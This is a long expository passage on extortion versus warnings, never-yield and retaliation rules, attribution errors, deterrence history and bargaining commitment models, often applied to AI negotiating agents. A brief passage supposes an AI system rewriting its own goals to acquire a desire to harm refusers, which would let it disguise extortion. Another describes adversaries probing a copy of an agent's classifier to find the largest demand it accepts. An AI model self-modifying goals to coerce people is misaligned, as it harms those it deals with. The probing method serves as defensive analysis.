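Elhauge calls the distinction between contrived threats and warnings purely factual, but one of the article's own cases suggests this is too strong. In 1849, three whaling ships found another stranded in the Arctic just before winter and bought its oil for very little. The stranded crew were better off than if nobody had come, but the Supreme Court refused to enforce the deal. Elhauge argues that the rescuers' threat to leave the oil was contrived because they would happily have taken it at the usual rate under salvage law. This argument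 depends on there being a usual rate, since without one nobody could say what the rescuers would have done if they couldn't bargain.

### Threateners who prepare in advance

A threatener can also give itself a reason to carry out the threat. Suppose the woman with the weak claim pays her lawyer a nonrefundable $3,000 before writing to the manufacturer. A trial will now cost her only another $1,000, and she can expect to win $2,400, so suing has become worthwhile. On Elhauge's reading, Schelling would call her letter a warning, because he looked at what was in the threatener's interest immediately before the threat. Elhauge would still call the threat contrived, because she would never have paid the lawyer without the prospect of a settlement.

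An AI system that could rewrite its own goals could give itself a desire to harm anyone who refuses its demands. It could then truthfully say that it was offering to give up something it wanted to do. The other side could recognize this as extortion only if it knew why the system had acquired the desire.

*Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on Nozick, discusses an employer who says he will close the business if his workers vote for a union. If he would rather stay open even with a union, but has committed himself to closing to sway the vote, he is threatening them. If he would rather close than run a unionized business, and only wants them to know, he is warning them. The disputed case is an employer who would rather close and says so to sway the vote. His motive for speaking may matter to a philosopher, but whatever it is, workers who vote for the union to show that they won't give in will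 lose their jobs.

Preparation alone is a poor sign of extortion, because ordinary bargainers prepare too. Unions build strike funds, employers stockpile goods, and buyers get quotes from rival suppliers. A rival's quote is useful even to a buyer who never mentions it, since she may decide to switch. But a strike fund is worth much less to a union that can't threaten to strike, so a test based on preparation would count many ordinary strikes as extortion.

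### What each side is entitled to

Moral tests avoid some of these questions about motives and hypothetical worlds. Alan Wertheimer held that a proposal is a threat if it would leave the target worse off than they ought to be, often because it would violate their rights. The bank has a right to the house, the injured woman has a right to sue, and in many countries workers have a right to strike.

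The blackmail letter can pass this test, because the stranger is usually free either to tell the man's wife the truth or to keep quiet. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that some theorists therefore also consider a proposal wrong if it unduly connects a legitimate act to a demand. Much then depends on what counts as "unduly." Elhauge points out that lawsuits usually end with one side taking money and agreeing to keep information about the other confidential, which literally fits the definition of blackmail.

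Entitlement can also be a bad guide to what will happen if a party refuses a demand. Suppose the lamp maker's costs double, and it would rather break its contract and pay damages than deliver at the agreed price. The furniture chain is entitled to that price, so the demand for more wrongs it, but if its agent refuses, the chain will get no lamps. The rule's supporters might answer that other suppliers will see this and keep their contracts, but the refusal would deter only those who would otherwise have made contrived threats.

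The table below compares the tests, assuming that the bank would profit from repossession, the injured woman has a strong claim, and the stranger would gain nothing from revealing the affair.

| Is it extortion if... | Mortgage | Strike | Lawsuit | Blackmail letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the harm is worse than what the target expected? | No | Depends on whether people expect work to continue without a contract | Yes | Yes |
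| the harm wouldn't happen without the threat? | No | Usually yes, but often true of the employer's refusal too | No | Yes |
| the threatener prepared in order to gain leverage? | No | Yes, if the union built a strike fund | No | Yes, if the stranger went looking for secrets |
| the harm violates the target's rights? | No | No, where strikes are legal | No | No, without the added condition |

The mortgage is the only case that every test classifies the same way. Kiener notes that some theorists have given up on a single concept of coercion, because what matters for assigning blame may differ from what matters for voiding consent. For an agent deciding whether to refuse, the most relevant question is whether the harm would happen anyway. But rights are much easier to check. An agent can read a contract and see that it allows a $40,000 surcharge, whereas only the lamp maker knows what it would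 do if it couldn't threaten anyone. People who use the same test can still disagree about a case if their standards of fairness differ.

### What misclassification costs

Since no test reliably separates extortion from ordinary disputes, it matters how many mistakes the policy can tolerate. Suppose an agent that settles every demand faces 4 extortion attempts and 6 ordinary disputes a year. Settling any one of them costs $10,000, refusing costs $30,000, and refusing and retaliating costs $50,000. Settling all 10 costs $100,000 a year.

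Now suppose the agent adopts the never-yield rule, and this deters all 4 extortion attempts. The 6 disputes remain. If the agent mistakes a share *f* of them for extortion, refuses those and settles the rest, its yearly cost is

6 × [10(1 − *f*) + 30*f*] = 60 + 120*f*

If the agent also retaliates whenever it thinks someone has carried out a threat, the loss from each mistake is 50 instead of 30, and the total is 60 + 240*f*. If one extortionist a year ignores the policy, that adds 30 for an agent that only refuses and 50 for one that also retaliates.

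| Share of disputes misclassified | Refusal, all extortion deterred | Refusal and retaliation, all deterred | Refusal, one attempt persists | Refusal and retaliation, one persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 90 | 110 |
| 1/12 | 70 | 80 | 100 | 130 |
| 1/6 | 80 | 100 | 110 | 150 |
| 1/3 | 100 | 140 | 130 | 190 |

With perfect deterrence, refusal alone beats settling everything if the agent mistakes fewer than a third of ordinary disputes for extortion, or 2 a year. If the agent also retaliates, the limit is a sixth, or 1 a year. With a single persistent extortionist, the limit for refusal alone falls to a twelfth, or one mistake every two years, and retaliation does worse than settling everything even if the agent never makes a mistake.

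These results depend on the mix of demands. If the policy deters *E* extortion attempts and leaves *D* disputes, refusal alone is cheaper than settling when the error rate *f* is below *E*/(2*D*), and refusal with retaliation is cheaper when *f* is below *E*/(4*D*). With 4 attempts and 60 disputes, the limits fall to 1/30 and 1/60. A purchasing agent handling invoices all day could easily have a mix like this, or one with even less extortion. But an agent known to settle everything may attract more extortionists. If it faced 8 attempts and 6 disputes, refusal alone would be cheaper than settling at any error rate below two thirds.

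The sums also assume that the policy doesn't change the number of disputes and that the agent recognizes every real extortion attempt. A reputation for refusing could discourage people with weak claims, which would help the agent, or drive away good suppliers, a loss the sums leave out. The assumption about recognizing extortion is harder to defend, because extortionists can make their demands look like ordinary disputes.

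### Demands designed to get through

An extortionist who knows which test an agent uses can try to pass it. If the test depends on what people normally expect, he can change what they expect. For example, a supplier that has delivered late for a year can start charging for punctuality. He can also present the harm as outside his control. *extortion and trade negotiations* gives the example of a negotiator who is personally happy with the terms but isn't sure he can restrain his army when it arrives. Schiller's example is a parent who doesn't want to go to the movies and tells a child that there may not be time for ice cream if they go.

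If the test for extortion is whether the harm would happen anyway, an extortionist can get around it by making the harm profitable to carry out. Before approaching Bob, Alice could find a rival who will pay her to ruin him, so that her demand looks like a request to match another bid. An agent that knew she had sought the rival only to pressure Bob could still recognize the extortion, but Alice has a strong incentive to hide her motive.

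Sometimes there is no plan to extort anyone. *extortion and trade negotiations* gives the hypothetical example of photographers who sell compromising pictures back to the couples in them. Some photographers may seek out the places where affairs happen in order to make money this way. Or they may all work there by chance, while those who work elsewhere can't make a living and change jobs. The couples face the same demands either way.

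An extortionist could get around a test based on rights by threatening only lawful harms, such as weak lawsuits or true but damaging stories.

Software agents may be especially easy to probe. Suppose an AI agent scores each situation for how much it looks like exploitation and avoids any action that scores too high. Someone with a copy of the agent could privately test thousands of demands on it, then send the largest one it accepts. The agent's designers could tell it to treat such a search as exploitation, but that helps only if the agent finds out about the search. They could also let it revise its scoring as it learns, as long as an adversary can't influence the revisions.

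The classifier can also miss extortion. If it misses a share *m* of the original 4 attempts, the agent pays 10 for each, or 40*m* in total. If all recognized extortion is deterred, refusal alone costs 60 + 120*f* + 40*m*. This is less than the cost of settling everything if 3*f* + *m* is below 1. With retaliation, 6*f* + *m* has to be below 1.

A broader definition of extortion lowers *m* but raises *f*, because the borderline demands it adds include honest claims as well as disguised threats. A narrower definition does the reverse. Only better information about the other side can reduce both errors at once. The error rates below are made up, but they show what is at stake in the choice:

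| Demands classed as extortion | *f* | *m* | Refusal alone | Refusal and retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any that threaten unexpected harm | 40% | 5% | 110 | 158 |
| Those whose harm probably wouldn't happen otherwise | 15% | 30% | 90 | 108 |
| Those that threaten something illegal | 2% | 80% | 94 | 97 |

Refusal alone does best here with the middle definition of extortion, while refusal with retaliation beats settling only with the narrowest one. Retaliation makes false positives more harmful and doesn't help with extortion that the agent fails to notice. This is a reason to require stronger evidence for retaliating than for refusing, and the blanket policy doesn't require it.

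Publishing the definition would affect both error rates. *extortion and trade negotiations* argues that settling on some default matters more than finding exactly the right one, because people can adjust once they know it. Honest suppliers could then word their claims so that the agent recognizes them, which would lower *f*. Extortionists would adjust too. If they all learned to pass as honest suppliers, *m* would reach 1 and refusal alone would cost 100 + 120*f*, because the agent would pay every extortionist and still refuse some honest claims.

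## False alarms, accidents and wrongly blamed parties

When the lamps failed to arrive on Friday, the furniture chain's agent blamed the lamp maker, but a storm had caused the delay. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, call this misperception, meaning that one side observes the other's actions imperfectly. They distinguish it from mistrust, which is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities. The two can reinforce each other, since an agent that already distrusts a supplier is quicker to see a late shipment as an attack.

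Misperception matters more for the retaliation rule than for the never-yield rule. An agent can only refuse a demand if someone has made one. The retaliation rule applies when the agent has suffered harm, which may have been an accident or caused by someone other than the party it blames.

### Firmness can deter or provoke

The political scientist Jervis (1976) contrasted two accounts of how conflicts start. In the deterrence model, one side makes concessions to keep the peace, and an aggressive opponent takes them as weakness and demands more. When the first side finally threatens to fight, the opponent doesn't believe it. In the spiral model, one side threatens or punishes the other to make it behave better, but the other becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first side decides it was too lenient and punishes harder. Two states with only minor differences can end up at war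 this way.

A blanket policy of never giving in makes sense in the deterrence model and is dangerous in the spiral model. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, argued that people who prefer one model to the other disagree about what a particular opponent wants, not about theory.

He also thought that governments overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who mean no harm tend to assume that others know this. In 1950, as American troops moved toward the Yalu River on China's border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders still believed it had no reason for alarm, so they attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility. An agent that retaliates by mistake can make the same error.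 It believes it was only responding to an attack, so when the innocent party hits back, it sees a second attack.

MIT OpenCourseWare's handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* suggests four questions for judging which model fits before choosing a policy: whether the other state has larger aims than it admits, whether its claims are legitimate, how strong it is, and whether getting what it demands would help it take more later. Concessions are most dangerous with an aggressor that knows it is one, because it will assume everyone else knows too and read any concession as weakness. They may be safer with a state that sincerely believes its claims are just, even if it is wrong.

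Motives, however, are hard to observe. Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, notes that Cold War planners inferred them from an adversary's capabilities and worst-case scenarios. This method makes almost any well-armed state look like an aggressor. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, argued that if fear is driving both sides, they should be preoccupied with defense, open to ways of reducing tension, and unwilling to seize new territory unless they think their safety depends on it. But each would also suspect the other's friendly gestures of being a trick, so frightened states can behave much like aggressive ones. Jervis concluded that scholars can rarely tell them apart by behavior alone and have to look in the archives.

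Even good evidence about motives can be ambiguous. Recent scholarship suggests that Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba partly to put pressure on the Western position in Berlin, which sounds aggressive. But Jervis thinks Khrushchev cared about Berlin mainly because he wanted to strengthen East Germany and keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, which sounds defensive.

Governments can't read each other's archives during a crisis, and an adversary that knew its private messages were being read could use them to deceive. The most useful evidence is probably a costly signal, a step that a peaceful state can accept but a state planning to attack would not want to take, such as scrapping equipment useful only for an invasion. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, a laboratory test of this idea, found strong support for the predicted direction of the effects.

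Some opponents fit neither model. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, Glaser (1992) points to states that are both greedy and insecure. Threats may frighten them, and concessions may tempt them. Jervis advises a government that can't tell what it is facing to choose a policy that won't fail disastrously if its guess is wrong. This means combining threats with reassurance and a credible willingness to consider the other side's interests, whereas the blanket policy includes only the threats. Jervis admitted that nobody had fully worked out how to combine them.

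### What one mistake costs in a long relationship

The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a rough idea of how much damage errors can do. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and they score these points (A's first):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose each move has a 1 percent chance of being the opposite of what the player intended. The least forgiving strategy is grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever. Without errors it is a powerful deterrent, since a player who defects once loses 2 points in every later round. But two grim-trigger players make 200 moves in 100 rounds, and the chance that none is an error is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. Half of all pairs stop cooperating within about 35 rounds. Over all 100 rounds,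 each player scores an average of roughly 1.9 points a round, instead of the 3 they would score without errors.

Tit-for-tat, a milder strategy, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. If A defects by accident, B defects in the next round, A defects in the round after, and they keep alternating. A second error may restore cooperation, but it is just as likely to leave both players defecting until another error occurs. In the long run, they spend a quarter of their time in each cell of the table, so each averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

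Making errors rarer does not raise this long-run average, because it delays both the first breakdown in cooperation and the next error that could repair it. Greater accuracy therefore benefits two tit-for-tat players only if their relationship ends before their results approach that average.

Two agents that both follow the retaliation rule can get into the same kind of feud after a single mistaken strike.

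Game theorists have found several ways to end such feuds. One is generous tit-for-tat, in which players sometimes forgive a defection, as people also tend to do in experiments with errors. If both players forgive 20 percent of defections, an accidental defection leads to four retaliatory ones on average before someone forgives.

An exploiter can try to take advantage of this generosity. A player who always defects against a generous player earns 5 points when forgiven and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.8. That is still less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. A subtler exploiter defects only occasionally. Each defection gains it 2 points immediately but loses it 3 in the next round if the generous player retaliates. On average, it comes out ahead only if the generous player forgives more than a third of defections.

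Contrite tit-for-tat takes account of who defected first. A player who defects by accident accepts one retaliation without retaliating in turn, and both players then go back to cooperating. Over those two rounds, each player gets 5 points in one and 0 in the other instead of 3 in each, so the error leaves each only 1 point worse off. A player who always defects gains nothing extra in the long run, because contrite tit-for-tat still punishes any defection it didn't provoke.

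Contrition works only if the player at fault knows that it made a mistake. Suppose A cooperated but B wrongly thought that A had defected. A sees B's retaliation as unprovoked and retaliates, which starts a feud. Contrition would help a supplier that knows it shipped late, but not one that shipped on time to a customer who misread the delivery record. Contrition also gives dishonest opponents a reason to invent grievances, if they can persuade the contrite player that it caused harm by accident.

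A third strategy, Pavlov, switches its move whenever its last payoff was low. If one of two cooperating Pavlov players defects by accident, both defect in the next round, get 1 each, and switch back to cooperating. Against a player who always defects, though, Pavlov keeps switching back to cooperation and gets 0 each time.

| Strategy | Long-run average against a copy of itself, 1% errors | Average for an opponent who always defects, ignoring errors |
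|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | about 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (forgives 20%) | about 2.95 | 1.8 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | about 2.98 | 1 |
| Pavlov | about 2.95 | 3 |

The best strategy also depends on what the other players do. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, which used tournaments and simulations, found generous tit-for-tat highly effective when the other players had not adapted to errors. When they had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even faster. *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* (Timmermans, 2021) found that the most forgiving strategies generally do best under noise but are also easier to exploit. The table only partly supports this, since contrite tit-for-tat does well in both columns. Its advantage comes from knowing who made the mistake, which agents often don't.

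### Who did it?

With only two players, the victim of an attack at least knows whom to suspect. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies a defender who faces several potential attackers and can't be sure which one is responsible, as often happens with cyberattacks. The defender may see an attack that didn't happen, miss one that did, or blame the wrong party.

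In 1998, the US Department of Defense discovered that someone was breaking into its networks through Abu Dhabi. The United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, and investigators at first attributed the attacks to Iraq. The government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

In the model, at most one attacker has an opportunity to strike at a time. The defender then sees a signal, such as the location of a server or the style of some malicious code. It works out how likely each attacker is to be guilty and retaliates if it is sure enough. If an attacker's gain is measured as a fraction of what retaliation would cost it, it attacks when

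gain > P(retaliation if it attacks) − P(retaliation if nobody attacks)

If a defender retaliates against a suspect 70 percent of the time after a real attack and 30 percent of the time when nothing has happened, attacking raises the suspect's risk of retaliation by only 40 percentage points. Retaliating after false alarms therefore weakens deterrence as well as harming innocent parties.

If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every alarm and suspects the others less. The others then have less to fear, so they attack more often too. A defender who always blamed the same party would let everyone else attack with impunity. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses in a cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, when North Korea was already an obvious suspect. For this reason, Baliga and colleagues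 argue against focusing American cyberdeterrence on Russia and China. That focus would encourage other attackers, whose attacks would in turn make Russia and China less suspect.

Better detection can make things worse if it doesn't also show who is responsible. In a hypothetical example with Iran as the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia each have an opportunity to attack a third of the time. Iran then improves its detection of Israeli attacks, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi:

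| | Iran misses it | It looks Israeli | It looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli attack, before the improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israeli attack, after the improvement | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi attack, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. Before the improvement, Israel takes 80 percent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50 percent. An attack that looks Israeli then has a 76 percent chance of being Israeli, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

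After Iran gets better at detecting attacks, an attack that looks Saudi would have only a 38 percent chance of being Saudi if the attackers behaved as before. Iran therefore stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which responds by attacking at every opportunity. The extra Saudi attacks lower the probability that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli to 62 percent, so Iran stops retaliating for those as well, and Israel also starts attacking at every opportunity. The chance of an attack in any period rises from 43 percent to 67 percent.

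Better information strengthens deterrence if it reduces false alarms or reveals attacks that Iran can attribute to the right party. But stronger evidence can also weaken it. If American investigators learn that some North Korean attacks contain a telltale piece of code, they may hesitate to retaliate when the code is missing. In another of the paper's examples, this hesitation leads North Korea to attack at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

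### What a defender should commit to

A defender who can commit in advance does better than one who decides after each attack. Retaliating can't prevent an attack that has already happened, so a defender who decides afterward gives deterrence too little weight. Baliga and colleagues show that with the best commitment, no attacker attacks more often than it would without one, and attackers usually attack less. The defender retaliates more often after some signals, but not necessarily after all of them.

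They illustrate this with a single attacker that has an opportunity to attack half the time. Half the time the attacker is so eager that only guaranteed retaliation would stop it. Otherwise, raising its risk of retaliation by 25 percentage points is enough. The defender may see a strong or a weak warning. A strong warning comes after half of all attacks and a sixth of the time when there is no attack. A weak warning comes a third of the time either way. The first two rows below are from the paper, and the third applies the retaliation rule to the same numbers, treating every warning as an attack.

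| Defender's policy | Retaliates after a weak warning | Retaliates after a strong warning | Opportunities the attacker uses | Retaliation when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides afterward | 50% | 50% | 100% | 25% |
| Best commitment | 0% | 75% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Retaliation rule | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The retaliation rule deters as many attacks as the best commitment, but it punishes an innocent party four times as often. A weak warning is as likely without an attack as with one, so responding to it deters nobody. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), a shorter policy paper by the same three researchers, recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it isn't.

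Real defenders don't know these probabilities so exactly, and a randomized policy is hard to verify. If a defender does nothing after a strong warning, onlookers can't tell whether it is following its 75 percent rule or has lost its nerve. A rule of always retaliating is easier to announce and check, which may be a reason to accept some extra mistakes when retaliation is mild, but a much weaker one when retaliation could kill people.

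### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because he thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had actually detected sunlight reflected off high clouds.

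An automatic retaliation rule triggered by these satellites would have launched Soviet missiles at the United States in response to sunlight. If the United States had followed the same rule, it would then have launched its own missiles in response to a real attack.

Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack. His judgment may not have been all that prevented a war. But if his superiors had waited, they would have been using discretion, which an automatic rule removes. A more careful rule that required both satellites and radar to detect an attack would have prevented a launch in this case. But ground radar detects missiles later in their flight, so waiting for it leaves less time to respond.

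False alarms are a particular problem when real attacks are very rare. Suppose a warning system detects every attack and gives a false alarm on only 1 in 1,000 days without one. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, about 99 percent of the system's alarms will be false.

### Discretion and the threat that leaves something to chance

Discretion can also invite attacks. If American planners had known that Soviet officers would dismiss any attack by only five missiles, they could have launched five with less fear of an immediate response. In the table above, a defender who decides afterward suffers twice as many attacks as one who commits in advance. Baliga and colleagues also find that giving the defender a milder weapon can weaken deterrence, because a defender who isn't sure who is guilty will be tempted to use it instead of a stronger one.

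These are good arguments for settling on a response in advance, but they don't show that a defender should retaliate on weak evidence. A defender can commit to retaliate only when the evidence is strong, as the best commitment in the table does.

The other side also has to understand a commitment. Shortly before the Spanish-American War, President McKinley gave a speech that he considered a strong warning to Spain over Cuba. According to Jervis, the Spanish were mainly worried about American aid to Cuban rebels, so they focused on other parts of the speech and passed quickly over the warning. A government that thinks it has made its threat clear may take the other side's next move as deliberate defiance.

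Schelling suggested a way to use a threat too terrible to carry out on purpose, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance." Suppose two countries are arguing over an island worth 5 to each, and each would lose 100 in a war. A threat to start a war over the island isn't believable. But one country could send warships into the disputed waters, where a collision or a nervous captain might start a war that neither government wants. If the risk of war is 3 percent, the country's expected loss is 3, which it might well accept for an island worth 5. The other country faces the same risk and should back down if it values the island at less than 3.

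A threat of this kind is easier to believe than a promise of certain retaliation because it doesn't require anyone to choose war. But it works only because the danger is real. If the two countries go through 20 such crises, each with a 3 percent risk of war, the chance of at least one war is about 46 percent. If both value the island at 5, the second country may send its own warships, which raises the risk further.

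Forces on alert are more likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Leaders who have let local commanders decide when to fire may also find it hard to stay in control. Jervis argued that in a situation like Chicken, war should not occur as long as both sides are minimally rational and either can still back down at the last minute. A country with a retaliation rule that nobody can override can no longer back down, and if its opponent has the same rule, neither can stop a war that starts by mistake.

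## When both sides have committed not to yield

Two agents that never yield can end up in a fight even if neither misreads anything. Suppose Alice and Bob know each other's payoffs exactly, and no storm or false alarm confuses them. Alice can bind herself to press her button unless Bob pays, and Bob can bind himself never to pay. If each has to choose before learning what the other has done, they face these outcomes (Alice's change first):

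| | Bob binds himself to refuse | Bob stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Alice binds herself to press | −$500, −$10,000 | +$1,000, −$1,000 |
| Alice stays flexible | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

Whoever commits first wins, as long as the other finds out in time. If both find out too late, the outcome is the top left cell of the table, and Bob's rule has cost him $9,000. The table shows that binding himself could have helped him only if Alice knew in time.

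Alice can defend her commitment with the same argument that Bob uses for his. Bob ignores threats because giving in would invite more of them, and Alice can ignore never-yield rules because giving in to them would lead more of her targets to adopt them. The logic of commitment doesn't favor the target over the threatener, though most people would side with Bob. The stakes even favor Alice, who risks $500 to win $1,000, while Bob risks another $9,000 to save $1,000.

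### Why both sides try to commit

Schelling saw bargaining as a struggle in which each side tries to convince the other that it can't retreat, but he worked from examples. The economist Vincent Crawford turned the idea into a formal model in 1982. Two people each announce a demand, and only afterward does each learn privately what it would cost to back down. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, restates the model so that backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole sum at stake. Each bargainer therefore turns out to be either free or stuck. If the probability of being stuck, *q*, is below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement. (In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy.)

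A rough calculation shows why. Suppose two people are dividing $100 and both plan to ask for $50, but each has an independent probability *q* of being stuck, meaning unable to back down from a demand. If one of them asks for almost everything instead, she gains nearly $50 when she is stuck and the other is free, with probability *q*(1 − *q*). She loses $50 when both are stuck, with probability *q*². If she is free, she can still settle for $50. When *q* is 0.3, she gains 21 percent of the time and loses 9 percent of the time, so the peaceful split doesn't last.

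Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, found that matters get worse if bargainers lose a little by trying to commit. In their model, an attempt succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the bargainer free to compromise. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, give a hypothetical example of how an attempt can fail. A country ties its position in climate talks to its emissions per person, but new evidence shows that those emissions are much higher than expected, which gives its negotiators an excuse to reconsider.

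The 2008 result relies on iterated strict dominance, which means eliminating any option that does worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, then repeating this with the options that remain. Pei (2025) sets out the steps in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*. Suppose the two sides split $100 equally if neither has committed, and an attempt to commit costs $1.

Staying flexible always does better than paying to commit to $50 or less. Once both sides have ruled out such commitments, a commitment to more than $50 can succeed only against a flexible opponent, who would accept a demand for $100 as readily as one for $90. So a side that would commit to $90 does better to commit to $100 with 90% probability and stay flexible otherwise. Against a flexible opponent, this mixture brings an average of $95 instead of $90, and against a committed one it does no worse and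 costs less. The same reasoning rules out every other demand below $100.

That leaves each side with two options, staying flexible or trying to commit to demanding everything. If *q* is 0.9 and the other side stays flexible, trying to commit brings $94 on average and staying flexible brings $50. If the other side tries to commit, the averages are $8.50 and $5. Each side therefore does better by trying, whatever it expects the other to do. But when both try, there is an 81 percent chance that both succeed and get nothing. Staying flexible doesn't solve this, because giving way to someone who demands everything also brings nothing.

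| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of conflict | Average for each if both try | Average for one who stays flexible while the other tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | $44.50 | $35 |
| 50% | 25% | $36.50 | $25 |
| 70% | 49% | $24.50 | $15 |
| 90% | 81% | $8.50 | $5 |

More reliable commitments lead to more fighting. But if attempts to commit never fail, the result changes again, because trying to commit against a committed opponent would just waste $1. Ellingsen and Miettinen find three possible outcomes. In two, one side takes everything. In the third, each side chooses at random whether to commit. With these numbers, each side then commits 98 percent of the time, they fight 96 percent of the time, and each ends up with $1 on average.

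Agents in this model use commitment to get as much as they can. But an agent with a never-yield rule may want only its fair half, and two agents that each insist on exactly $50 will agree at once. Whether a population of such agents avoids conflict therefore depends on whether they agree on what is fair.

### Commitments that fade or cost something to break

Later models change how long commitments last and the penalty for abandoning them. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments decay at random, and an uncommitted negotiator can make a new one. The two sides start with incompatible demands and hold out until one commitment decays, which delays the deal instead of preventing it. The terms are more equal when commitments decay faster.

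The two sides agree immediately if every commitment expires at the end of a bargaining round. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) gives the example of delegates who go home for new instructions whenever talks fail. The side making the offer has no reason to commit, since it can propose what it wants. The side receiving the offer commits to the largest share that the proposer would rather concede than wait another round. If each round of delay reduces the value by a tenth and talks can go on for many rounds, the proposer gets about 47 percent and the responder 53. The furniture chain and the lamp maker could benefit similarly from instructions that lapse every evening.

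A penalty for backing down can also restrain demands if it rises with the amount conceded, because a greedy demand then makes the opponent less willing to yield. Suppose you have demanded $60 of the $100, and each dollar you concede embarrasses you as much as losing 50 cents would. If the other side has also demanded $60, backing down gets you $40 minus $10, which is better than the nothing you get if both sides hold out. If the other side has demanded $90, backing down gets you $10 minus $25, so you hold out. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), bargainers who face such penalties agree immediately, provided they can always renegotiate a wasteful plan. Without that condition, they may start with extreme demands and soften them over time.

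Dutta's 2011 paper had already found a similar effect in a single round of bargaining. Disagreement disappears if both sides face the same uncertain penalty for backing down and learn its size almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. The penalty must also be able to take any value from zero to more than the whole sum. If the two sides' demands conflict, the side that asked for more backs down, so each wants to ask for slightly less than the other. But disagreement remains possible when the penalty can only be zero or more than the whole sum. An AI agent that nobody can reprogram before the deadline is much closer to this all-or-nothing case than a politician who would lose some votes by compromising.

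Precedent can help too. In Pei's model, two people bargain repeatedly, and each division becomes the starting point for the next negotiation. Anyone who gives way to an unfair demand therefore starts the next round in a worse position, which is close to the usual argument for never yielding. Pei proves that if both sides are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which each commits to a fair half in almost every period, even though one might expect the fear of setting a precedent to cause constant fighting. The proof doesn't guarantee that two particular bargainers will reach such an equilibrium.

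When more than two parties bargain, the outcome depends heavily on whether the others can make a deal without a stubborn one. Miettinen and Vanberg find that if a deal needs unanimous consent, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay, and the delay gets worse as the number of parties grows. If a deal can go through with even one party left out, every equilibrium in their model is efficient, because the parties compete to be included. A never-yield agent is therefore much less dangerous to a group that can leave it out, though the agent may then get nothing.

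### Pretending to be stubborn

Bargainers can delay agreement for a long time even if almost none of them have made a real commitment. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models a negotiation in which a few bargainers on each side are truly stubborn. They always demand the same share and accept nothing less. The rest are flexible but can pretend to be stubborn by making the same demand. Someone who admits to being flexible has in effect conceded, since the other side will then hold out. So two flexible bargainers may both pretend, each waiting for the other to give up.

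Suppose two bargainers are dividing $100, 5 percent of bargainers on each side truly insist on $60 while the rest only pretend to, and each day of delay costs 1 percent of the value of a deal. A flexible bargainer who gives in gets $40, so waiting another day costs her 40 cents. If the other side gives in first, she gets $20 more. Waiting is therefore worth it only if the other side has at least a 2 percent chance of giving in that day. In equilibrium, each side gives in at that rate. Half of all negotiations last more than 17 days, and anyone still holding out after about 150 days truly insists on $60.

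Only one pair in 400 never agrees, but the delay is expensive. A flexible bargainer can expect the equivalent of $40 today, compared with $50 from an immediate equal split. If the stubborn bargainers insist on $90 instead, a flexible bargainer can expect only $10, and half of all negotiations last more than nine months.

A bargainer who can choose among several stubborn types to imitate may do better with a modest one. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, gives a formula for how often the weaker side must give in at the start. If one side demands $55 and the other $60, with the other numbers unchanged, the greedier side has to give in immediately 28 percent of the time. If only 0.1 percent of bargainers are truly stubborn, this rises to 54 percent. The other side's modest demand leaves the greedier side more to lose by waiting, so the greedier side runs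 out of reasons to hold out first. Abreu and Gul show that with a wide enough range of types to imitate, delay disappears as the share of truly stubborn bargainers approaches zero, and the more patient side gets the larger share of the money.

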